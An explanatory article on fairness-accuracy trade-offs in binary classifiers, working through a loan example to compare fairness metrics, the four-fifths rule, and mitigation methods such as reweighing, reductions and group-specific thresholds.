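# The accuracy cost of fairness interventions, and whether ensembles reduce it

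## Group fairness, F1 and what is meant by a cost

Group fairness, in machine learning, is the idea that a model's decisions should be similar for different demographic groups, such as women and men or younger and older applicants. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to make decisions about people, and a model trained on past records often favors one group over another. Bias mitigation methods change the training data, the training procedure or the finished predictions to narrow the difference between groups, but they often make the model worse at its original task. Researchers call this loss the accuracy cost of fairness, or the fairness-performance trade-off. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, which combines several trained models into a single prediction. Whether it works depends a good deal on the definitions of "fair", "accurate" and "cost", each of which has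 several in current use.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Binary classification means giving each case one of two labels, such as "will repay" and "will default". One label counts as positive (1) and the other as negative (0). In fairness research the positive label is usually the outcome a person would want. Most classifiers first compute a score that rises with the likelihood of the positive label, then compare it with a threshold, as a lender does when it approves everyone above a certain credit score. Below, "selecting" a person means giving that person the positive label.

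To illustrate the definitions with invented numbers, suppose there are 200 loan applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The positive label means that the applicant would repay. The applicants' scores are calibrated, so 60% of the people who score 0.6 in either group would repay.

| Score | People in A | Expected positives in A | People in B | Expected positives in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
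| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 34 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive recorded label, here 58% for A and 34% for B. The scores work the same way for both groups at every level, and the groups differ only in how many people are at each level.

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the classifier selects 60 people from A and 30 from B. Each of the 200 people falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are selected people who would repay, and false positives (FP) are selected people who would not. False negatives (FN) are rejected people who would repay, and true negatives (TN) are rejected people who would not.

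| Group | TP | FP | FN | TN | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 13 | 57 | 30% | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Both | 69 | 21 | 23 | 87 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (TP + TN) divided by everyone, which gives 156/200 = 0.78. Precision is the share of selected people who are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP), or 69/90 = 0.77. Recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier selects, TP/(TP + FN), or 69/92 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it simplifies to

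F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here that is 138/182 = 0.758.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so correct rejections count towards accuracy but not F1. The two can therefore move by different amounts, or even in opposite directions, when a classifier changes. The difference matters most when one label is rare. A lender that rejected all 200 applicants would be right 108 times, for an accuracy of 0.54, but its F1 would be zero.

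F1 also depends on which label is called positive. If rejection is the positive class, F1 for the same decisions is 174/218 = 0.80. Macro-F1, the average of the two values, is 0.78. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells and runs from −1 through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1; here it is 0.56. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tracked 11 such metrics because earlier evaluations had mostly reported one or two. An advertiser who wants to reach low-income households, for example, needs high precision on the low-income label, so a study that reports only accuracy is of little use to them.

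### Four measures of group fairness

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. In the example, group A's rate is 60% and group B's is 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, here 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Two procedures with the same ratio can have very different gaps. A scholarship that goes to 6% of one group and 3% of another also has a ratio of 0.5, but a gap of only 3 percentage points.

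The usual threshold for the ratio is 0.8, which comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that hiring requirements could be illegal because of their unequal effect on racial groups, even if the employer did not consider race. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of August 1978, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such an effect, called adverse impact. Smaller differences may also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers.

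The second exception matters in practice. If 60 of 100 are selected in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 6 of 10 and 3 of 10, the ratio of selection rates is still 0.5, but Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule lost its exceptions when computer scientists adopted it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned it into a formula under which a dataset "has disparate impact" whenever the ratio is 0.8 or less, and noted that their version leaves out statistical significance. They also divide by the majority group's rate, whereas the guidelines divide by the highest rate of any group. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*,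 objected that the formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding. Courts put more weight on significance tests, and an employer or lender can still defend an unequal practice as a business necessity. Watkins and colleagues also pointed out that the ratio changes if it is calculated from rejection rates. In the running example these are 40% and 70%, so the same decisions give a ratio of 0.57 (or 1.75 if inverted).

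The legal basis for the guidelines has since weakened further. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still face disparate impact claims because the opinion lacks the force of law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has now approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Machine learning researchers still use the 0.8 threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), published two months after the Justice Department's opinion, counts a ratio below 0.80 as a failure. In fairness experiments, the threshold is best read as a convention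 that doesn't determine whether a system is legal.

A more basic problem is that statistical parity ignores the recorded labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. They also objected that parity forbids a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would select 58 people from A and 34 from B, a ratio of 0.59, and would fail the four-fifths test.

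Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that condition on the label:

- Equalized odds requires that groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Formally, the prediction must be independent of the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups) once the true label is fixed.
- Equal opportunity keeps only the first half of this: people who would repay must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to.

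A perfect classifier always satisfies both. The classifier in the example has true positive rates of 0.83 and 0.62, an equal opportunity gap of 0.21, and its false positive rates differ by 0.15, so it satisfies neither. Studies often average the two gaps into the average odds difference, which is 0.18 here. So a calibrated score and a single threshold do not by themselves produce equal error rates, a point that Hardt and colleagues credit to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The rates differ here because most of A's repayers score 0.9, while B's are spread over the lower scores (see the first table), so a single cutoff misses more of B's.

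The example looks perfectly fair on one measure. The classifier classifies 78 people correctly in each group, so the error rate difference, which Chen and colleagues also tracked, is zero. The same set of decisions has gaps of 0.30, 0.21, 0.18 and 0, depending on the measure, so anyone who reports a "fairness gap" has to say which one they mean.

### What a cost is

The cost of a mitigation method is the fall in a performance metric against a stated baseline:

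cost = metric of the baseline − metric of the mitigated model.

A negative cost is a gain. To interpret a figure such as "fairness cost two points", a reader needs to know the metric, the baseline and the runs over which the researchers averaged. The usual baseline is the same learning algorithm, trained on the same data with no mitigation. Chen and colleagues, for instance, trained each unmitigated model 50 times, reshuffling the dataset each time and splitting it into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and used the mean of the 50 results as the baseline. They then did the same with each mitigation method applied.

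Every metric in this calculation also assumes that the recorded labels are correct, and sometimes they are not. Feldman and colleagues remarked that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the old accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. A measured cost is therefore a loss of agreement with the records, which may not mean worse decisions.

The volatility of a metric is its standard deviation over repeated runs, which an average over those runs hides. Performance varies from run to run because each split puts different people in the test set and many training algorithms involve chance. In the running example, suppose we keep the scores and the threshold fixed and repeatedly draw the 200 labels according to the scores. The number of correct decisions will average 156 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so accuracy will average 0.78 with a standard deviation of about 0.027,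 or nearly three points, even without retraining the model. A single test on 200 people therefore could not reliably detect a true cost of two points.

Fairness gaps are even noisier because they are calculated from fewer people. Group B has only 34 expected positives, so selecting one more of them raises its true positive rate by about three percentage points.

A fairness intervention can lower a model's average score or change how much that score varies between training runs, and it can do either without the other. Suppose a mitigated model still averages 0.78, but its scores vary twice as widely between runs. Its average cost is zero, but a bank that trains and deploys a single model has taken on more risk, because that model may score well below the average. Another mitigated model might vary little between runs but score reliably two points worse. Ensembles might help with either problem,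 but an experiment that reports only means cannot show whether they reduce the variation.

The two quantities are also confused in the statistics that researchers use to call a cost "large". Chen and colleagues classed each change by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation, and counted 0.8 or more as a large effect. Losing half a point of accuracy is a large effect if the standard deviation across runs is half a point (d = 1), and a small one if it is two points (d = 0.25). A "large" effect in this sense is easy to distinguish from noise, but its size is a poor guide to how many people get a wrong decision.

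### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on costs comes from a few public datasets. The table uses Chen and colleagues' versions. Row counts differ slightly between papers because researchers clean the files differently.

| Dataset | People | Task | Protected attributes | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Predict income above $50,000, from 1994 US census data | Sex, race | Lower income, 75.2% |
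| COMPAS | 6,167 | Predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, reoffends within two years | Sex, race | No new offense, 54.5% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Predict good or bad credit risk | Sex, age | Good credit, 70.0% |
| Bank | 30,488 | Predict whether a Portuguese bank's client takes out a term deposit | Age | No deposit, 87.3% |
| MEPS | 15,830 | Predict health care use, from a 2015 US medical survey | Race | Low use, 82.8% |

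Researchers usually handle one protected attribute at a time, so these five files yield eight tasks (Adult with sex, Adult with race, and so on). Some differences between the files affect how accuracy losses should be interpreted. On Bank, a model that predicts "no deposit" for everybody reaches 87.3% accuracy with an F1 of zero on the favorable label, so accuracy alone is nearly useless there. On German Credit, a 30% test set holds 300 people, so each additional error lowers accuracy by a third of a percentage point. A 30% test set from Adult holds more than 13,000 people, so its averages are steadier.

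Adult also has very unequal base rates, with 31% of its men and 11% of its women labeled high-income. A perfect classifier would have a disparate impact ratio of about 0.35, so any model that reaches 0.8 on this dataset must disagree with some of the recorded labels. In COMPAS, the favorable outcome is no new offense, which the file codes as 0, so an F1 score computed on label 1 measures how well the model finds reoffenders.

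## How bias mitigation methods change a classifier

The simplest way to stop a classifier from treating groups differently is to delete the protected attribute from its inputs, but this is seldom enough. The lender's rule in the running example already ignores group, yet it selects 60% of A and 30% of B. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the protected attribute. On Adult, men's selection rate exceeded women's by 16.5 percentage points when sex was an input and by 16.7 points when it wasn't. Other columns correlate with sex, including one that records whether a person is a husband or a wife. On Dutch census data, the deletion reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

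Mitigation methods therefore use the protected attribute to correct for it. Researchers call them pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing methods, depending on whether they act before, during or after training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proved that, for statistical parity and equal opportunity among other measures, the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness limit applies a different threshold to each group. It also derived a method of each kind for reaching that classifier. In the running example, this means raising the threshold for A, lowering it for B, or both. The methods below differ in how directly they move those thresholds and in what they lose by doing so.

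### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders developed, gives each training example a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of people who would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually do. Combinations rarer than independence predicts get weights above 1, and more common ones get weights below 1. In the running example, half the applicants belong to each group and 46% of all applicants would repay, so 23% of applicants would be repayers from A if group and repayment were independent. The actual share is 29%.

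| Group and label | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 58 | 23% | 29% | 0.793 | 46 |
| A, would not repay | 42 | 27% | 21% | 1.286 | 54 |
| B, would repay | 34 | 23% | 17% | 1.353 | 46 |
| B, would not repay | 66 | 27% | 33% | 0.818 | 54 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 46%. The lender then trains an ordinary model with any algorithm that accepts weights. For algorithms that don't, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling, which duplicates people from the underrepresented combinations and drops people from the others. They also tested massaging, a blunter method that rewrites labels. It would relabel 12 non-repayers in B as repayers and 12 repayers in A as non-repayers, which also gives each group a base rate of 46%.

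Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose the lender retrains on the weighted records of these 200 people, with the old score as the model's only input. Each score level includes people from both groups, and their weights largely cancel out. The weighted share of repayers is still 0.60 at a score of 0.6 and 0.40 at a score of 0.4, so the new model selects the same people as before, 60 from A and 30 from B.

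Suppose the model also has group as an input. Within A, the weights multiply the odds of repayment at every score by 0.62. The weighted share of repayers among people who score 0.6 is then 0.48, so the model rejects them. Within B, the weights multiply the odds by 1.65. The weighted share among people who score 0.4 is then 0.52, so the model accepts them. This has the same effect as moving A's threshold to 0.62 and B's to 0.38. The model selects 40 people from A and 50 from B, so the gap reverses, and accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.74.

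The same weights can have no effect or overshoot, depending on the model's inputs. The weights equalize the average label in each group, but selection rates depend on the share of each group that ends up above the threshold. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* makes a related distinction between independence inside a fitted model and independence in its decisions. The two differ because the model may fit the data imperfectly and because a fixed decision rule turns probabilities into yes or no. The paper reports that two existing fairness methods became drastically fairer after they were modified to target the actual decisions.

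Real datasets fall between the two cases above because they have many features that partly reveal group membership. Kamiran and Calders claimed only that a classifier trained on balanced data was "likely" to discriminate less. In their census experiments, reweighing kept accuracy high but did worse than massaging and preferential sampling, which resamples by duplicating or dropping the people nearest the decision boundary. With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the selection gap on Adult from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

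The learning algorithm also mattered. Kamiran and Calders used massaged data to train a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each person based on the labels of the k most similar people, and varied k from 1 to 19. A larger k makes the classifier less sensitive to individual records. As k rose, accuracy and the remaining gap both rose, so less of the correction carried over to the more stable classifiers.

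Reweighing reduces accuracy at the training step because the learner minimizes a weighted error, while test accuracy counts every error equally. In the example, an error on a B repayer counts 1.7 times as much as an error on an A repayer. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a standard formula, the 200 weighted records are about as informative as 188 unweighted ones. The loss is small here but grows as the base rates move further apart.

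### During training: the reductions method

Reweighing sets its weights once, before the model has made any decisions. One improvement is to train a model, measure its fairness gap, adjust the weights and train again. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm with guarantees. The algorithm is called a reduction because it converts the fairness problem into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems.

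The starting point is a constrained problem:

minimize the error rate, subject to |selection rate of group − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group.

The user chooses the tolerance ε, and Agarwal and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1. For equalized odds, the constraint applies separately to people with positive labels and people with negative labels.

One method trains a classifier under fairness constraints by setting up a game between two algorithms. An auditor sets a penalty for violating each constraint, and a learner finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. After each round, the auditor raises the penalties on constraints that the latest classifier violated and lowers the others, and the learner trains again.

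For given charges, the learner's task is weighted classification. With two equally large groups and statistical parity, the charges reduce to one number, δ, which is added to the loss for selecting someone from A and subtracted for selecting someone from B. A wrong decision on an A repayer then has weight 1 − δ, because rejecting that person avoids the charge, and a wrong decision on an A non-repayer has weight 1 + δ. These weights are swapped for B. If δ is 0.2, the four weights, in the order of the table above, are 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8, which are close to the reweighing weights of 0.793, 1.286, 1.353 and 0.818. One round of the game is therefore nearly the same as reweighing, but the game keeps adjusting the weights based on the resulting decisions.

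A learner that has both score and group as inputs will select someone from A if the score exceeds (1 + δ)/2 and someone from B if it exceeds (1 − δ)/2. In the running example, when δ is below 0.2, nobody's decision changes, and the rule selects 60 from A and 30 from B. Just above 0.2, the rule drops the 20 people in A who score 0.6 and adds the 20 people in B who score 0.4, so it selects 40 and 50. No value of δ gives equal rates. The auditor moves δ back and forth around 0.2, and the learner alternates between the two rules.

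The algorithm solves this by keeping both rules. It outputs all the classifiers from the game and decides each case by drawing one of them at random. Here it would draw the original rule a quarter of the time and the other rule three quarters of the time. On average that selects 45 people from each group, so statistical parity holds, and accuracy is 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.74 = 0.75. The method combines several models, and *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, 2022) lists it among earlier uses of ensembles for fairness.

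Some lenders would not accept a decision that depends on a random draw. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a deterministic version, which tries a grid of charges, trains one classifier for each and lets the user pick. In the example, the user would have to choose between a gap of 30 points and a gap of −10. The grid grows quickly with the number of groups. For statistical parity, two groups need a one-dimensional search, while four groups need three dimensions, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too computationally demanding.

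The accuracy loss in this method comes mostly from the constraint itself, since the learner looks for the most accurate mixture that satisfies it. Three further errors come on top:

- The algorithm measures error and selection rates on a training sample, which differs from the population.
- It caps the size of the charges, so it may not fully enforce a constraint.
- It stops after a finite number of rounds.

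More computation can shrink the last two as far as the user likes, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error. That error is larger for fairness than for accuracy, because the error rate is estimated from the whole sample, while each group's selection rate is estimated only from that group. For most families of classifiers, it shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving the uncertainty about a group's selection rate takes four times as many people from that group. For equalized odds, the relevant number is even smaller, because it counts only people in a particular group with a particular label.

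Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing, massaging and the threshold method described next on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Reweighing produced classifiers that were accurate for their level of disparity, but that level was often substantial on test data. The threshold method brought disparity to a level indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar disparity. Almost every method reduced disparity without much loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data. The comparison covered only four datasets and one or two learning algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how often larger losses occur.

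### After training: separate thresholds and coin flips

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known version together with their two fairness criteria. It requires each person's score and group, plus a labeled sample to estimate how scores relate to outcomes in each group, but doesn't require the features or access to the training procedure.

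Their method works with the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"), which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The running example has four score levels, so each group's curve has four points besides the origin:

| Lowest score selected | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
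|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender can keep the cutoff for A, where the true positive rate is 0.83, and lower the cutoff for B. Approving everyone in B who scores at least 0.4 gives a true positive rate of 0.85, which is slightly too high, so the lender approves each B applicant who scores exactly 0.4 with probability 0.89. The true positive rates are then equal, and accuracy is 0.76. With a continuous score, the lender could use two fixed cutoffs and wouldn't need to randomize.

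Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both rates must match across groups, which means the groups must be at the same point on the plot. With one threshold per group, the lender can do this only where the curves meet, which may be only at the corners, where it selects everyone or no one. If the lender randomizes between two thresholds within a group, it can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on that group's curve. This lets it reach any point under each curve (strictly, under its convex hull, which is the curve with any dents filled in). The lender then picks the best point that lies under both curves.

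In the example, the two curves cross at a true positive rate of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.31, and that point is the most accurate choice. To reach it, the lender selects everyone who scores 0.6 or more, and among people who score 0.4 selects 7% of group A and 93% of group B. Accuracy is again 0.76. Two applicants from the same group with the same score can receive different answers, which may be hard to justify to the one refused.

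The two groups' curves do not always cross. If one lies below the other everywhere, the lender has to use the lower curve for both groups, discarding some of the score's information about the better-predicted group. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a lender who wants to recover the lost accuracy has a reason to collect better data on the group that the model predicts poorly.

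Equalized odds lowers accuracy much more if the lender has only the final yes-or-no decisions. The lender can still achieve it by reversing some decisions at random. In the example, the best solution withdraws about a fifth of A's approvals and approves about a tenth of B's rejected applicants. Accuracy falls to 0.72, compared with 0.76 when the lender has the scores, because random reversals are as likely to change clear cases as borderline ones. Chen and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which calculates the probabilities for changing output labels. A poor result for it shouldn't count against methods that adjust thresholds on the score.

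The quality of the score also limits the result. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the ideal score, the true probability of the positive label given all the features and the group, gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds or equal opportunity. With an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most proportional to the distance between its distribution and the ideal score's within each group and label. This is a reason to train the most accurate model possible and correct it afterwards, if the correction sample is large enough. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) found that estimating group thresholds can be highly sensitive to noise in small samples. They instead choose target true and false positive rates for each group, then look for the randomized thresholds that meet those targets while changing as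 few of the original decisions as possible.

Post-processing also requires each person's group at the time of decision. Kamiran and Calders ruled this out for their own methods, partly because a decision-maker could be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". Reweighing and the reductions method need the protected attribute only during training. But a fair rule that can't use group when making decisions may be much less accurate. In the running example, the groups have the same number of people as each other at 0.6 and at 0.4, so a rule based on the score alone can achieve exact parity only if it selects the same proportion of people at 0.9 as at 0.1. The best such rule approves the people who score 0.6 and rejects everyone else, including the strongest applicants, for an accuracy of 0.58. Real datasets have more features, some of which act as proxies for group, so the loss of accuracy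 is usually far smaller.

### Three other common methods

Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method for neural networks and other models trained by gradient descent. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a predictor alongside an adversary, a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the goal is equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label. Each update to the predictor reduces its own error but leaves out any change that would reduce the adversary's error, and adds a change that increases it. The predictor therefore loses accuracy wherever these aims conflict. The method reached equalized odds to within 1% on the Adult dataset, though Zhang and colleagues warned that convergence is hard to guarantee.

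Learned fair representations, a pre-processing method, replaces each person's record with their probabilities of belonging to each of several prototypes, or typical profiles. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, chose the prototypes by minimizing a weighted sum of three penalties: for differences between the groups' average probabilities, for failing to reconstruct the original records, and for wrong predictions. The method loses accuracy because a later classifier cannot use any detail that the prototypes fail to preserve.

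Reject-option classification changes only the uncertain predictions. *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that the method assumes bias is most likely to have affected ambiguous cases. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, implements it by giving the favorable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one to the advantaged group within a band around the decision boundary. If the band covers scores from 0.4 to 0.6, the running example selects 40 people from A and 50 from B with an accuracy of 0.74, the same result as reweighing when group is an input. Changing decisions near the boundary lowers accuracy only slightly, since a person who scores 0.6 is nearly as likely to default as to repay, but the accuracy lost per changed decision rises as the band widens.

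## Why equalizing groups can cost accuracy, and when the cost disappears

Every method described so far narrows a fairness gap by changing the decisions made about some people, and some changes lose more accuracy than others. The minimum accuracy loss from a fairness requirement is the smallest loss among all sets of changes that satisfy it. If the scores are calibrated, as in the running example, this minimum takes only a few lines to calculate.

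### The cost of a changed decision

An applicant who scores s would repay with probability s. Selecting this person is the right decision with probability s, and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − s. Accuracy is therefore highest when the lender selects everyone above 0.5 and rejects everyone below. Reversing one of those decisions replaces the larger probability with the smaller, which loses |2s − 1| expected correct decisions. That is nothing at a score of 0.5, 0.2 at a score of 0.6 or 0.4, and 0.8 at a score of 0.9 or 0.1. For a whole population,

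accuracy lost = (sum of |2s − 1| over everyone whose decision changes) / (number of people).

Statistical parity requires the lender to close a gap of 30 people. Rejecting someone from A or selecting someone from B narrows the gap by one. Accuracy falls least if the lender makes these changes among the 20 people in A who score 0.6 and the 20 in B who score 0.4, and 30 of these 40 are enough. Each change loses 0.2 correct decisions on average, so 30 changes lose six out of 200, and accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.75.

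Under equal opportunity, the lender has to close a gap of 21 points in true positive rates. Selecting one more B applicant who scores 0.4 reaches, on average, 0.4 more of the group's 34 expected repayers, which raises B's rate by 1.2 points. Rejecting an A applicant who scores 0.6 lowers A's rate by only 1.0 point. Either change reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so the lender should make all the changes in B. It needs about 17.8 of them on average, which lowers accuracy by 1.8 points.

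| Requirement | Cheapest changes | Decisions changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 | Select more of B's 0.4 scorers | 18 | 1.8 points |
| Equal opportunity | Select more of B's 0.4 scorers | 17.8 | 1.8 points |
| Equalized odds | Select more 0.4 scorers, nearly all from B | 20 | 2.0 points |
| Statistical parity | Select B's 0.4 scorers, reject A's 0.6 scorers | 30 | 3.0 points |

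Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a general version of this result for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. In their model, a detention is worth 1 if the defendant would have committed a violent crime and 0 otherwise, minus a fixed amount c. If c is 0.5, the rule with the highest net benefit is also the most accurate. With no fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c. Under statistical parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group.

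The proof for statistical parity is that any rule satisfying it detains the same share of each group, and detaining the riskiest people within each group prevents the most crime. The proof for equal false positive rates starts from any rule that doesn't use thresholds. Such a rule must detain some people while releasing riskier people from the same group. If the court releases some of the low-risk detainees, many of whom would not have offended, it can detain a larger number of high-risk people before the false positive rate returns to its old level. The new rule therefore detains more future offenders at the same false positive rate.

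The theorem assumes that the court knows each person's true risk given their features and can infer their group from those features. It also assumes that all crimes are equally harmful, that all detentions are equally costly, and that risk varies smoothly, with no cluster of people at exactly the same level. The running example violates the last assumption because it has four score levels.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the whole accuracy-fairness frontier, meaning the lowest possible cost at each level of fairness. Their cost is the distance between a person's probability and the threshold, averaged over the population and counting only people whose decision the constraint changes. With a threshold of 0.5, this is the formula above, except that they charge half a unit per error. Three properties follow:

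- The cost is zero up to whatever level of fairness the unconstrained classifier already has.
- When the fairness measure is a difference in selection rates, the frontier is convex, so each further step towards parity costs at least as much as the one before. In the running example, the first 40 changes cost 0.2 each and any beyond that cost 0.8.
- The frontier depends on the population alone. A method trained on limited data can lose more than this, and an experiment can only estimate the frontier from the models it trains.

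### What makes the cost large or small

The accuracy lost to parity depends heavily on how many people score near the threshold. Suppose the lender buys better data and can now sort applicants more sharply. A has 50, 10, 10 and 30 people at the four score levels, and B has 20, 10, 10 and 60. The base rates are still 58% and 34%, and the lender still selects 60 people from A and 30 from B, but accuracy rises to 0.84. Parity now lowers accuracy by six points, because only 20 of the 30 decisions that must change are for people near the threshold, and each of the other ten changes loses 0.8 expected correct decisions. With perfect foresight, the lender would select 58 people from A and 34 from B, and parity would require 24 decisions that it knows to be wrong, lowering accuracy by 12 points.

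In this example, parity reduced accuracy more when the lender had better information, but the fair classifier still became more accurate each time (0.75, then 0.78, then 0.88). A large measured loss may therefore mean that the original model was good. Equal opportunity, by contrast, causes no loss of accuracy under perfect foresight.

With perfect foresight and two groups of equal size, statistical parity lowers accuracy by half the difference in base rates, here 12 points. If the base rates were equal, parity would not reduce accuracy in that case, but it still could when the scores are imperfect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a court that detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. In their example, 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend. The score sorts black defendants into levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but it gives every white defendant 20%. The court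 therefore detains some black defendants and no white ones, even though the score is calibrated. They present this as a way for a malicious decision-maker to discriminate, but it could also happen unintentionally if the court had poorer data on one group, in which case the remedy would be better data on that group.

Differences in the spread of risk have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with equal average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. A single threshold gave that group higher detention and false positive rates. Groups with different risks could still have equal rates at one threshold, but this is unlikely.

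The cost also depends on whether the classifier can tell which group a person belongs to. When it can't, Menon and Williamson showed, the best rule for statistical parity gives each person their own threshold, based on how likely they are to belong to each group. For two groups of equal size, it is

threshold = 0.5 + λ × (probability that the person is in A − 0.5),

where λ sets how strongly the rule favors parity. If the classifier knows the group, the probability is 1 or 0 and the formula gives two thresholds. A λ of 0.2 puts them at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, exactly where the cheapest changes are.

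Now suppose the lender sees only the score. Of the 50 people who score 0.9, 40 are in A, so the formula raises their threshold. Of the 70 who score 0.1, only 20 are in A, so it lowers theirs. People who score 0.6 or 0.4 are equally likely to be in either group, so their threshold stays at 0.5. No decision changes until λ passes 1.33, when the threshold for the 0.9 scorers rises above 0.9 and the lender rejects all of them. This produces the score-only rule from the previous section, which has an accuracy of 0.58. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points when the lender can't use group membership and by three when it can.

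Most real cases lie between these two. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that group-specific thresholds are optimal for any population and a wide class of fairness scores, as long as the decision rule can treat groups differently. The rule can do this if its inputs include the protected attribute or other features that reveal the group at least approximately.

With Menon and Williamson's formula, a lender can train one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, combine their predictions, and then adjust λ without retraining either model. On the German Credit dataset, this method generally matched an earlier one that builds the constraint into training, and it made fewer errors at high levels of fairness.

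### Several criteria at once

The accuracy losses above come from imposing one criterion at a time, but some criteria conflict with each other, such as predictive parity and statistical parity. Predictive parity requires equal precision, meaning that selected people from each group are equally likely to repay. In the running example, precision is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B. Equalizing it with the least loss of accuracy means rejecting 15 of the 20 people in B who score 0.6, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A lender could therefore satisfy predictive parity by cutting the selection rate of B, the disadvantaged group, from 30% to 15%.

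Requiring both criteria together lowers accuracy by 12 points, to 0.66, while requiring them separately lowers it by only 3.0 and 1.5 points. The lender must select the same number of people from each group, with the same number of expected repayers among them. The best choice is to select 30 people from each group, 21 of them expected repayers. B's 30 strongest applicants include exactly 21 expected repayers, but A's include 27, so the lender has to reject some strong applicants from A and approve weaker ones from A instead.

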